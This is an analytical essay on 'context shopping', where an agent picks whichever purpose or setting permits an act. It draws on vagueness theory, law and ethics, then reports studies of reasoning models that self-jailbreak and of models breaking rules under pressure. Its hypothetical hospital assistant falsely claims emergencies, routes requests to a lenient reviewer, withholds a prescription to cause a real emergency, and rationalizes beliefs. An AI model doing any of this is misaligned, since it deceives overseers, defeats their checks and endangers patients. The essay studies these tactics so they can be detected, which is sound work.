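# Context shopping when permissibility thresholds vary with purpose

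## Rules whose thresholds depend on purpose

Many rules forbid an act only past a certain threshold, and that threshold depends on the act's purpose. Someone who finds a wallet may open it and read the cards inside to return it to its owner. If the same person read the cards out of curiosity about how a stranger lives, most people would call it prying, even though the finder would learn the same information.

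A rule's threshold is the degree of some quantity, such as intrusion or risk, above which the rule forbids an act. An act's context is the purpose, task description or setting under which someone judges it. A threshold is purpose-relative if it is higher for some purposes than for others. Such thresholds are common in law, medicine and ordinary manners, and they matter for proposals to limit what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may do. They are open to abuse because an agent that can choose the context may pick the one whose threshold permits what it already wanted to do. "Context shopping" is a descriptive label for that practice. It has no settled literature of its own, so the relevant material comes from the philosophy of vagueness, law, moral theology and AI research.

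### Vague words and moving cutoffs

Rules often rely on vague words such as "excessive", "dangerous" or "intrusive". According to Åkerman (2012), in *Contextualist theories of vagueness*, a vague word seems to have blurred edges, and it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. It is also tolerant, meaning that a small enough difference never seems to affect whether it applies. Finally, it gives rise to the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. Repeating this step enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap.

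Many vague words are also gradable, which means that they are tied to a scale, such as height, age or cost. A gradable word applies past some cutoff on its scale, and the cutoff can move with the speaker's purpose. Delia Graff (later Delia Graff Fara) illustrates this in *Shifting Sands* (2000) with the phrase "enough grains of coffee for Smith's purposes". If Smith wants a drink to wake him up, it seems that one grain fewer could never make the difference between enough and not enough. But if he wants to tip a finely calibrated balance by adding coffee grounds opposite a stack of twenty quarters, one grain can make the difference, and nobody would find it strange to say so. Smith's purpose determines both how much coffee is enough and whether the line between enough and too little looks sharp or blurred.

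The standard for a word like "bald" can shift with the speaker's purpose even when the comparison group stays the same. Graff gives the example of a casting agent who turns an actor away from the part of Yul Brynner, who had no hair at all, because the actor is "not bald". The next day she considers the same man for the part of Mikhail Gorbachev, who had a little hair, and tells him that at least he is bald. She means bald for a man on both days, but the role she has to fill has changed the standard. A change in comparison group, which can make the same man tall for a cyclist but not for a basketball player, therefore can't explain every such shift.

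Graff's own analysis explains why. On her account "that car is expensive" means that the car costs significantly more than is typical. More generally, a thing *x* of kind *K* is expensive if and only if

cost(*x*) is significantly greater than norm(*K*),

and "tall" and "old" work in the same way on their own scales. Context enters this formula at two points. One is the norm. A dog of fourteen is old if the norm is the age up to which dogs usually stay healthy, while someone who calls a dog of twenty old may have in mind the age that dogs usually reach. The other is significance, because whether a difference is significant depends on its size and also on somebody's interests. Graff calls the question of whose interests these are "a delicate question" and mostly sets it aside. In conversation little hangs on it. In a rule a great deal does, because the person who wants to act and the person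 who would bear the consequences have different interests, and each would draw the line in a different place.

"Intrusive" fits the formula fairly well, because an act is intrusive if it reaches significantly further into someone's affairs than some norm allows. A question about drinking habits is routine from a doctor and rude from a new colleague. The formula fits other kinds of phrase less well. Graff worked out her account for adjectives and thought that nouns such as "heap" would need case-by-case treatment. Kennedy (2006), in *Vagueness, Context Dependence and Interest Relativity*, likewise found it unclear how the analysis extends beyond gradable words. Applying the account to a verb phrase such as "intrudes on a person" is plausible because intrusion comes in degrees, but it goes beyond the adjectives Graff covered.

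Graff's theory also implies that a person who approaches a limit in small steps, asking each time whether going slightly further would cross it, will keep answering no. Two amounts are "the same for present purposes", in her sense, when telling them apart would be more trouble than it is worth. A cook who spills a few grains from the coffee scoop, for example, does not replace them. When a speaker actively compares two nearly equal cases, they count as the same, so a vague word applies to both or to neither. The word still has a cutoff, but it never falls between the cases being compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classes this view as a kind of epistemicism, the position that vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can locate, though on Graff's version the boundary also moves as the speaker's interests change.

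However, speakers can choose the cutoff only within the middle of the scale. A pale greyish-blue book can be "the blue one" on a shelf of greyish-red books and "the gray one" among cobalt-blue books, and Graff allows that the choice of word is largely up to the speaker. But "green" does not apply to the colour of the sun under any standard, and whatever the standard for "tall", anyone taller than a tall person is tall.

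Graff's theory is related to contextualism about vagueness, the view that vagueness consists in a special kind of sensitivity to context. Contextualists hold that as a speaker moves along a series from clear cases to clear non-cases, the range of things the word covers shifts with her state of mind, or with what the conversation has already accepted, so she never has to separate two neighbours. Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, objected that context-dependent words keep their meaning when a sentence leaves them unspoken. For example, "Hannah lives here and Bill does too" must mean that both live in the same place. The sorites paradox is just as gripping in the form "if that is a heap, then that is too, and if that is, then that is", yet on this principle the meaning of "heap" could not shift within it. Diana Raffman, a contextualist, replied that vague words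 do not behave like "here", since in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea" the word "big" carries a different standard for each animal. Elbourne (2019), in *Vagueness, contextualism, and ellipsis*, challenged Stanley's principle with a counterexample. If a coup takes place while someone is slowly saying that Sarah likes the current government and Mary does now, the two women like different governments.

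Making a rule more precise will not stop its threshold from moving with purpose, whichever side is right about what vagueness is. Åkerman shows that an expression can be vague without ordinary dependence on context, and can depend on context without being vague. "Tall relative to American professional basketball players in 2010" fixes the comparison group but is still vague. "Above the exact average height of the relevant group" is precise, but who satisfies it changes with the group. Similarly, a regulation could set a different exact decibel limit for concerts, building work and sirens, and it would still matter who decides which category a given noise belongs to.

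### Cases that a rule did not foresee

Some cases are undecided because nobody thought of them when the rule took shape. In the 1940s, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the way a word's meaning leaves such unforeseen cases undecided. He asked whether people would still call something a cat if it grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. The ordinary meaning of "cat" doesn't settle this. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which a sharper definition can remove, because no definition can provide for every possibility.

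The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart held that because the wording alone does not settle such cases, an official has to choose between the competing interests, here the peace of the park and the pleasure of the children. Similarly, a custom that developed around wallets does not settle whether the finder of an unlocked phone may read its messages to identify the owner.

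Contextualists about vagueness have borrowed the term "open texture" and use it more narrowly. Åkerman explains that they call a vague word open-textured because its meaning and the facts together do not settle some cases, which then depend on context. In either sense, the rule leaves room for judgement, and whoever describes the case to the judge can influence that judgement.

### Boundaries as a safety rule for AI

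Several AI safety researchers have proposed building rules around the boundaries of people and groups. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network or a national border. Theories of bargaining assume that each party has a fixed fallback if talks fail, and Critch argues that a party has one only if boundaries give it somewhere safe to go. He also holds that whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether certain boundaries hold, including those of the human body and mind.

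Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* collects the work that followed and names the formal definition of safety as one application. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, has pursued that application. The hope is that respect for boundaries is easier to specify than all of human values, so a rule against violating boundaries could be part of what an AI system must provably satisfy.

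Such a rule needs a threshold because boundaries let some influence through. Critch later defined them in terms of "the approximate causal separation of regions" in physical or abstract space, a definition Lakin quotes. Because the separation is only approximate, ordinary actions cross boundaries. Speech moves the air in another person's ear, a vaccination breaks the skin, and an AI system that answers a question changes what the user believes. One commenter on Critch's post observed that boundaries typically need holes to be useful. A ban on every crossing would forbid conversation. The rule therefore has to rely on a boundary predicate, a phrase such as "intrudes on a person" that marks when a crossing counts as a violation. This predicate is as vague and gradable as "expensive".

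Consent can settle whether some boundary crossings are permissible. Critch describes an employee who wants to hug his boss in a culture with a norm against touching people without their consent. Asking permission is the accepted way to cross that boundary. But people don't ask permission before calling out to a passer-by, and an unconscious patient cannot give it. In such cases, people judge the crossing by its size and purpose.

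Critch also wants boundaries to mark real divisions in the world that do not depend entirely on the judgement of the living system inside. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that there is one correct place to draw them. They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that to test for any of these properties, an observer must first make a choice that the system does not dictate. They call the full set of these choices a reference frame.

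Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary between an agent and its surroundings with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick belongs either to the person who is acting and perceiving or to the surroundings. Similarly, an engineer can count a learning program's whole neural network as the agent or only its last few layers, and quantities such as the best available policy change with that choice. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Goals are too easy to assign, since an observer can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive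 if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts. Because agency requires all four properties, Abel and colleagues conclude that it too is relative to a frame.

Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument, without a formal proof, and leave open how anyone should choose a frame. This weakens their claim that the choice is arbitrary, because an observer may have to choose a frame and still have good reasons to prefer one. They themselves mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible guide.

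Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of perspective, so that it can no longer serve as an objective feature of a system. They focus instead on how a system processes information, and treat it as a candidate for agency only if its past activity changes how it transforms inputs. A thermostat does not qualify. Their objection, made in a footnote, identifies a drawback of frame-dependence but does not show that the thesis is false. They also grant that the line between a system and its environment is fuzzy, particularly where one system sits inside another.

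That concession is enough to cause trouble for a boundary rule. Suppose a rule forbids an AI system to intrude on a person. Reading her phone is plainly an intrusion if the phone counts as part of how she remembers and thinks, but not if she ends at her skin. Whoever draws the boundary therefore decides whether the rule forbids reading the phone before anyone has discussed a threshold.

### Why let the threshold move

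A single cutoff for every purpose would avoid some of these difficulties, but it would be too strict for some searches of the wallet or too loose for others. If the owner is lying unconscious on the pavement, a passer-by may go through every compartment and unfold every paper in search of an allergy card or a prescription, and the owner would almost certainly want her to. A rule that allowed her to read only the name on the first card, which is enough to return a lost wallet, would forbid that search. A rule loose enough to permit it would also let a bored stranger read the owner's letters. A cutoff in between would still restrict the rescuer's search while letting the stranger see more than he should.

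Thresholds vary with purpose because they depend on how the harm an act does compares with the good it might do. Two people who do the same thing for different purposes may do the same harm but different amounts of good. Smith needs to count grains when he works at the balance, but doing so for a cup of coffee would waste his morning. A rule that permits the rescuer's search and forbids the stranger's has to take into account what the search is for.

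## How choosing the purpose loosens the rule

A threshold that depends on what an act is for restrains an agent only if the agent cannot simply decide what the act is for. The argument has five premises:

1. A rule permits an act in a context if the act stays within that context's threshold, and otherwise forbids it.
2. Thresholds differ, so one context can permit an act that another forbids.
3. The agent can influence the context in which others judge its act.
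4. The agent is an optimizer, meaning a person, institution or AI system that searches its options for the one that best serves its goal, and its options include contexts as well as acts.
5. Its goal favours an act that its true context forbids and some other context permits, and reaching that other context costs less than the act is worth.

The agent will therefore obtain the looser context before it acts. The act then falls within the threshold in force, so an inspector who compares the act with that threshold will find no violation.

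### A small model

Write *d*(*a*) for the degree of an act *a*, such as how far it intrudes on someone, and *t*(*c*) for the threshold of a context *c*. The rule permits *a* in *c* if and only if

*d*(*a*) ≤ *t*(*c*).

Now let the agent choose freely from a set *R* of contexts. At least one of them permits the act exactly when *d*(*a*) is no greater than the highest threshold in the set. The agent therefore faces a working threshold of

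*T* = max *t*(*c*), taken over every *c* in *R*.

An invented example will make this concrete. An AI assistant at a hospital is carrying out a billing audit, and it could finish sooner if it opened patients' private medical records in full. The assistant "wants" to do this only in the sense that its search ranks the option highest. On a scale of intrusion from 0 to 100, opening the records counts as 60. The hospital's rule has four contexts:

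| Context | Threshold | Opening the records (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 80 | Permitted |
| Billing audit | 45 | Forbidden |
| Scheduling | 20 | Forbidden |
| Marketing | 5 | Forbidden |

The act is 15 points over the limit when judged as an audit. But if the assistant can choose the context freely, its effective threshold is 80 and it is allowed to open the records.

Lowering the marketing threshold to 0 and the audit threshold to 30 would not help, because the working threshold would still be 80. Adding a context can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so a generous new exception for medical research would loosen the rule for every agent able to claim it, including those that do no research. Lowering the emergency threshold to 59 would stop the assistant, but it would also stop a doctor who needs the same records to treat an unconscious patient.

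An agent usually has to give something up to reach a context. Let *k*(*c*) be the value of what it gives up to reach *c*, and let *g* be what it gains from the act compared with the best thing it could do in its true context. The agent shops whenever a context that permits the act has *k*(*c*) < *g*. Its working threshold is then the highest *t*(*c*) among the contexts with *k*(*c*) < *g*, so the rule is loosest for the agents with the most to gain from exceeding it.

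Suppose the assistant expects to lose 30 units of its own goal by claiming an emergency. Writing a plausible justification accounts for 10 of these, and a one-in-ten chance of a 200-unit penalty for the other 20. If opening the records is worth 25 units to the assistant, it will stay within the audit threshold. If opening them is worth 40, it will claim the emergency. Doubling the chance of a penalty would raise the expected loss to 50, so the assistant would no longer gain from the claim even when opening the records is worth 40.

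Real hospitals have exceptions of this kind, and they can be easy to use. Many record systems grant access according to a person's job but let staff override the restriction when they need a record unexpectedly. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides. Staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was also so large, and the recorded reasons so often predefined or uninformative, that nobody could feasibly have audited it for misuse. The ordinary permissions may have been too narrow for the work, and Rostad and Edsberg used the more informative reasons as a starting point for redesigning them. But the hospital could not have told from its log whether staff were using overrides because the permissions were too narrow or because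 they were prying.

### One act, many true descriptions

An agent can often reach a looser context without lying. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe pointed out in *Intention* (1957) that a man's single action can be described as sawing a plank, sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks or making a squeaky noise with the saw. If Smith has forbidden anyone to touch his planks, the description the man offers matters a good deal.

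Anscombe later turned this point against Immanuel Kant. Kant's test for an act is whether the agent could will that everyone act on her maxim, the principle on which she acts, including what she does, in what circumstances and to what end. As Schumski (2017) recalls in *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions and the Scope of Moral Principles*, Anscombe objected that Kant's "rule about universalizable maxims" is useless until somebody stipulates which descriptions of an action are relevant. This difficulty is now known as the problem of relevant descriptions, and O'Neill discusses it in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions* as part of Anscombe's wider attack on modern ethics.

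An unscrupulous agent can try to exploit this problem by making a maxim more specific. "I will lie to a lender whenever I need money" fails Kant's test, because lenders would stop believing anyone if everybody did it. "I will lie to a lender on a wet Tuesday to buy a green rowing boat" may well pass, because so few people would ever be in a position to follow it. In *A New Kantian Response to Maxim-Fiddling*, Sneddon discusses the long-standing suspicion that anyone can subvert the test this way for any action, by designing a maxim that is sure to pass. He finds the existing replies unsatisfactory and builds his own from two of Kant's formulations of the moral law, the one about universal laws and the one about treating people as ends. His reply draws on a Kantian notion of an offence against morality itself. If he is right, someone who fiddles with a maxim does something wrong in addition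 to whatever wrong the act involves.

Courts face the same difficulty, which Michael Coenen, a scholar of American constitutional law, calls the problem of "input characterization". Before a court can apply a constitutional test, it has to decide how to describe what it is testing, and more than one description may be accurate. If a city refuses a permit for a march through its centre, for example, it is both managing traffic and restricting political speech. American courts usually defer to cities on traffic and examine restrictions on speech much more closely, so the city's lawyers can truthfully present the case as one about traffic, while the marchers' lawyers can truthfully present it as one about speech.

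Defining "purpose" more precisely would not remove the choice of purpose. Graff imagines a precise substitute for the word, under which something becomes one of Smith's purposes if and only if he types into his electronic diary that he intends to do it. She uses it to show that the puzzle about coffee grains survives even when "purpose" is not vague. A hospital that took the purpose of each search from a drop-down menu would be using much the same definition. Nobody could dispute which purpose the assistant had selected, but the assistant would still completely control the selection.

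However, the facts limit how the assistant can truthfully describe what it is doing. While it audits bills, it can say that it is checking a charge, reviewing a course of treatment or looking for errors that might harm a patient. If nobody is ill, it cannot truthfully say that it is treating an emergency. To get the threshold of 80, it has to lie or find some other way into the emergency context.

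### Four ways to obtain a context

The easiest way to loosen the rule is usually to redescribe the act. The assistant changes the description without changing the act or the judge, for instance by entering "emergency care" as the reason for opening a file. A reviewer can catch a false description by comparing it with the patient's condition, but a selective one is harder to catch because every statement in it is true.

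An agent can also keep the description of the act the same but take it to a different judge. The assistant might send its request to a night clerk who approves nearly everything instead of to the records office. It need not deceive anyone, and each judge may apply the rule in good faith. To see what went wrong, someone would have to know that there were several judges and that the assistant picked this one.

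A more drastic method is to change the facts. Suppose the assistant also handles repeat prescriptions, and it holds one back until the patient collapses. The emergency is now real, and any doctor would want the records open. A reviewer who checks will find that the patient is ill. To discover the abuse, the reviewer has to look at what happened before the request, when the assistant could still have prevented the emergency. Many legal systems similarly limit the defence of necessity for people who caused the danger themselves. This method tends to impose a greater burden than the others, often on somebody else.

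Finally, the agent may come to believe that the context applies. The assistant notices a slightly abnormal blood result, reasons that the patient could be in danger, and concludes that this is an emergency. It then gives "emergency care" as its reason and believes it. Checking for lies would not reveal the bias, which entered earlier, when the assistant decided how much weight to give the blood result. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning when people do it. Some AI models have similarly assumed that a request had a harmless purpose or that a real computer system was only a simulation.

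These methods call for different checks. Comparing the stated reason with the facts can expose a false description, but it doesn't help when the agent has caused a real emergency. Having a single reviewer for all requests would prevent routing, but it wouldn't help with an agent that has talked itself into a belief.

### Loosening by search alone

A rule can loosen just because reviewers sometimes make mistakes and the agent can keep trying, even if every reviewer is competent and nobody designed any of the rule's contexts to be lax.

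Suppose a reviewer accepts a wrong description 5% of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* wrong descriptions succeeds is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

The chance of success is about 51% with 14 tries and passes 90% with 45. Better reviewing lowers this chance, but even at an error rate of 1%, an agent would need only 69 tries to have an even chance of success. A person would probably give up or attract attention long before then, but a program could submit 69 requests in a few seconds.

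The calculation depends heavily on the reviewers' errors being independent. If one reviewer refuses a request because she has already checked that the patient is well, rewording it will not change her mind, and in the extreme case 14 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. Errors are closer to independent when each request goes to a different person who hasn't seen the earlier refusals. An agent that learns from each refusal may do better than the formula implies, because its later descriptions will avoid whatever exposed the earlier ones.

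Errors about the threshold have a similar effect. Suppose the hospital has published no numbers, and 20 reviewers each judge how much intrusion an audit can justify. Their judgements are normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. A reviewer picked at random will apply a threshold of 40 on average, but an agent that can find the most lenient of the 20 will on average get a much higher one.

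How much higher follows from the statistics of extreme values. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected largest of *n* draws from a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations above the mean:

(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)^4.

For *n* = 20 this is about 1.87, so the loosest of the 20 thresholds averages about 58.7. The assistant's request is at 60. A reviewer picked at random has about a 2% chance of approving it, but there is roughly a 37% chance that at least one of the 20 would.

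Most of the loosening comes from the first few alternatives. The loosest of five reviewers averages about 51.6, the loosest of a hundred about 65, and the loosest of a thousand about 72. Cutting the number of reviewers from a thousand to a hundred would therefore lower the loosest reviewer's average by only about 7, and a rule with five possible reviewers is still noticeably looser than a rule with one.

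This effect is closely related to what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. A company that estimates the returns on many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect a lower return than it estimated, even if its estimates are right on average, because it is likely to have picked a project whose return it overestimated. Similarly, the reviewer who grants a request is likely to be one who set the threshold too high.

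This can happen without anyone intending to evade the rule. An engineer might program the assistant to reword and resubmit any request that fails, to cope with forms that reject unusual punctuation. The program would keep whichever wording got through, and so would unintentionally select for lenient contexts.

### Where the argument fails

In many settings, at least one of the argument's premises is false. If every context has the same threshold, choosing among them gains nothing. An absolute ban on selling medical records works like this, because no purpose makes a sale acceptable. Even when thresholds vary, shopping cannot change whether many acts are permitted. In the hospital example, every context permits an intrusion of 5 or less and forbids one above 80. For an assistant that is really doing an audit, the choice of context matters only for intrusions above 45 and up to 80.

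The argument also fails if the agent cannot influence the context. For example, the emergency declaration might be triggered by a bedside monitor that the assistant cannot access, with readings that others interpret without its input. But this independence is easy to overestimate. An assistant that cannot declare an emergency may still influence the context by writing the summary a nurse relies on when she declares one.

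There is also no abuse if the act really serves the looser purpose. If the assistant opens a file because the patient has collapsed and the doctor needs to know her allergies, then 80 is the right threshold. But defining when an act is "really" for a purpose takes some work. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) develops a formal definition, with medical records as a main example. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows hospital staff to use records only for certain purposes, such as treatment and billing. In the paper's example, a physician takes an X-ray and sends it, with the patient's record, to a private practice that he owns. He says he wanted a diagnosis, but the hospital's auditor suspects he did it for the fee.

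Tschantz and colleagues define an act as being for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose and the act was not redundant. To check for redundancy, the auditor removes the transfer of the record from the steps that led to the diagnosis. If the X-ray already showed what was wrong, the remaining steps would still have produced a diagnosis, so the transfer was not for treatment. They considered requiring that the act be necessary, but rejected this as too strict. A physician who must consult one of two specialists doesn't need either of them in particular, yet his referral to whichever he picks is still for diagnosis. The act also doesn't have to succeed, so a test that finds nothing can still have been for diagnosis if it had some chance of working.

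An auditor can apply the definition by modeling the physician's options as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each result of each action. The auditor scores the results only by the quality of the treatment and works out the best plans. If none of them includes the transfer, the auditor concludes that the physician did not make it for treatment. If a best plan does include it, the auditor can't conclude that treatment was the purpose, because the same act could serve both treatment and profit, and the auditor sees only the act. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that a physician who sincerely pursued treatment but missed the best plan would also come under suspicion.

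In the running example, non-redundancy limits what a real emergency can justify. Reading a collapsed patient's list of allergies contributes to her care, but the assistant could almost certainly skip her marriage counselling notes from ten years earlier without affecting the treatment.

### Telling shopping from legitimate choice

People often choose the contexts of their acts, mostly for good reasons. A patient who doubts a diagnosis asks another doctor. A nurse who must give a reason for opening a file gives the true one. Banning every choice of context would therefore forbid much ordinary conduct.

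One way to separate shopping from legitimate choice is to ask whether the agent would have named the same context if that context's threshold had been strict. Suppose the hospital lowers the threshold for emergency care from 80 to 10 and changes nothing else. A doctor with an unconscious patient would complain that the rule was dangerous but would still call the situation an emergency, because the doctor's choice of context depends on the patient's condition. An assistant that had called its audit an emergency to open the records would no longer have a reason to do so, because its choice depends on *t*(*c*).

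As it stands, the test is too harsh on people who change what they do in order to comply. Suppose an ethics board gives studies a lighter review if their data are anonymous. A researcher removes the names from her data to qualify, and she would not have done so if anonymous studies had faced the full review. She fails the test, although she did what the board hoped to encourage. Removing the names made her study less intrusive for the people in it, whereas the assistant opens the same records whatever it calls the task. The test should therefore apply only when the agent performs the same act under either label.

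The timing of the test also matters. Once the assistant has withheld a prescription and let the patient collapse, it would call the situation an emergency under any threshold, because it is one. The assistant therefore passes a test that covers only the label. The test has to cover the whole plan, including whether the assistant would have withheld the prescription if emergencies had carried a strict threshold. The same applies to beliefs. An assistant that has convinced itself of an emergency will sincerely report one, so the useful question is whether it would have reached that belief if nothing had depended on it.

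Mixed purposes are harder to classify. Tschantz and colleagues describe a traveller with a work meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. He would drive if he were attending only one, but he wants to attend both, so he flies to each. If a flight counts as being for every event that he needed as a reason to take it, then both flights are for both events, and the lecture's organizers should pay for his flight to New York, which seems wrong. Tschantz and colleagues leave the case unresolved and suspect that it requires a better model of how people plan. If an assistant opened a file for two weak reasons, one medical and one financial, its purpose would be just as hard to classify.

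Some authorities deliberately leave the choice to the agent. A married couple in the United States may file their taxes jointly or separately, and most couples pick whichever costs them less. They would choose differently if the thresholds were different, so by the test they are shopping for a context. They have done nothing wrong, because the law allows both options and lawmakers expect people to compare them. The test can show that a threshold drove the choice, but whether the choice was an abuse depends on whether the authority behind the rule meant to allow it.

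This test is usually hypothetical for people, since nobody can make a physician repeat the same afternoon under a different rule. An auditor could run it on a software assistant by giving it the same files many times, telling it in half of the runs that the emergency threshold is 80 and in the other half that it is 10. Suppose the assistant claims an emergency in 30% of the lenient runs and 4% of the strict ones. If it would also make every claim from the strict runs under the lenient threshold, then about 87% of the claims in the lenient runs depended on the threshold. The experiment would not show which claims those were, and an assistant that recognized the experiment might behave better during it than in ordinary use.

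## Reasoning models that assume a harmless purpose

A model often has to guess why a user is asking. It might reasonably explain shoplifting methods to a shop owner but refuse to explain them to someone who plans to steal, so its threshold for helping depends on the user's purpose. If the user gives no purpose, the model can assume one. Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that some models assume a harmless purpose even when the request is plainly criminal.

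Yong and Bach studied reasoning models, language models trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer. In one example, a user asks for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop. The model's reasoning suggests that the user could be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the request doesn't mention security testing, and the model then helps. Users often invent such cover stories to get around a model's safety training, a practice known as jailbreaking. Yong and Bach call the behaviour in their example "self-jailbreaking" because the model writes the cover story itself. The model "assumes" a purpose only in the sense that it writes the purpose into its reasoning and continues as if it might be true.

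This resembles the hospital assistant that convinces itself there is an emergency. The model deceives only itself, and it needs just one sentence of reasoning to reach the more permissive context.

### What the experiment found

Yong and Bach compared safety-trained models with reasoning models, which are versions that developers had trained further on mathematics, code or science problems. The reasoning models were all open-weight (anyone can download them) and had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Each model received 313 harmful requests from the StrongReject benchmark. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful compliance, so even a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail counted, because it scores 2.

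OpenAI's GPT-5 then looked for self-jailbreaking sentences in the reasoning. To check its accuracy, Yong and Bach labelled 250 chains of thought by hand, containing nearly 8,300 sentences. They had flagged 93.9% of the chains of thought that GPT-5 flagged, and GPT-5 caught 93.0% of the ones they had flagged.

Before the reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. Afterwards they gave harmful answers to 60% to 95%. Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of these answers came after at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. Yong and Bach acknowledge that other mechanisms may explain the rest.

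The share that involved an assumed purpose is probably smaller still, because GPT-5 was used to identify rationalizations of any kind. Yong and Bach sorted 100 examples by hand and found some that appealed to harmless intentions, hypothetical situations, fiction or education, but also some that speculated about legal exceptions or argued that an answer might do some good. A model can argue that a burglary manual would help society without assuming that the user has a harmless purpose.

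The extra training had not erased the models' ability to recognize harmful requests. In over 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning also stated that the request was harmful or illegal. This is partly expected, because GPT-5's instructions defined self-jailbreaking as rationalization by a model that "clearly understands that the request is harmful". A separate test, in which Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models whether each request was safe or unsafe, is more informative. The models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time.

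The reasoning training also didn't obviously teach the models these excuses. One of the models, s1.1, learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the phrases common in its excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", in that data.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, independently found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models, and also named it "Self-Jailbreak". In 93.7% of its unsafe answers, DeepSeek-R1 had recognized the danger and then overridden its own judgement. Across five models, the most common override was to add a warning and answer anyway (57% to 59% of cases), followed by reinterpreting the user's intent as harmless (37% to 41%). Together, these figures imply that roughly 38% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers involved a harmless reinterpretation. That may overstate how often the model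 invented the purpose itself, because the requests came from WildJailbreak, which includes many jailbreak attempts with their own cover stories.

A reasoning model may also comply with a harmful request without rationalizing it. According to *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), models in the R1 and s1 families often recognize harmful intent but solve the task anyway, because their training so strongly favours solving whatever they are given. This would explain the warnings in Mao and colleagues' data, and perhaps many of the harmful answers in which GPT-5 found no rationalization.

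### Supplied and self-supplied contexts

A context is supplied if someone else gives it to the model, for example in the user's message or the operator's instructions, and self-supplied if the model introduces it without being told. Many experiments show that models respond to supplied contexts, but this is weaker evidence of context shopping because whoever wrote the prompt chose the context.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, tested supplied contexts using a framework from criminology they call "Diamond–Guardian", which combines four conditions for fraud (pressure, opportunity, rationalization and capability) with the presence or absence of a guardian who could prevent it. In one experiment, seven open-weight models filled in records from fixed facts in five scenarios. In the scenario about reporting an album's sales, the ordinary rule required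 the model to use the actual sales records, while an alternative publicity rule gave 50,000, a number from the distribution ledger, as the figure for journalists. The alternative rule did not instruct the model to lie, but following it produced a false record.

On average, alternative rules of this kind raised the share of distorted records from 1.2% to 24.8%. The share rose in 18 of the 35 combinations of model and scenario and fell in none. It rose for all seven models in the album scenario but did not change in 17 of the 28 combinations in the other scenarios. The models could report accurately, since they filed a faithful record in 94.5% of runs under the ordinary rule.

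Qi and colleagues point out that a human fraudster invents his own rationalization, whereas here the prompt supplied it. The result may show only how models follow instructions that come with a justification. An office junior who sends journalists the figure his employer told him to send has not shopped for a context, though he may be doing wrong.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) varied the context more widely. Twelve models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant, chose a printer toner supplier. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, compared with $2,800 for the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance by Google's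 Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because the parents saw the fine as a price.

A user's plea of urgency had the largest effect. It reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less when the rule was neutrally worded and the fine was small. The models rarely hid what they were doing, and 96% of the 6,743 noncompliant answers mentioned the regulation.

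Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the twelve models. These averages make rule-breaking look somewhat more common than it was, because one of the three wordings explicitly made the rule optional and allowed the company to use any supplier. A model that bought the cheaper toner under that wording broke no rule.

Both studies support one part of the argument for context shopping, that a model's working threshold changes with the context, but neither shows a model choosing the context. Okamoto and colleagues' assistant accepted an urgent deadline that a user presented, but did not seek one out. An experimenter could test for such a choice by offering a model several reporting rules and seeing whether it picks the one that allows a result it already favours.

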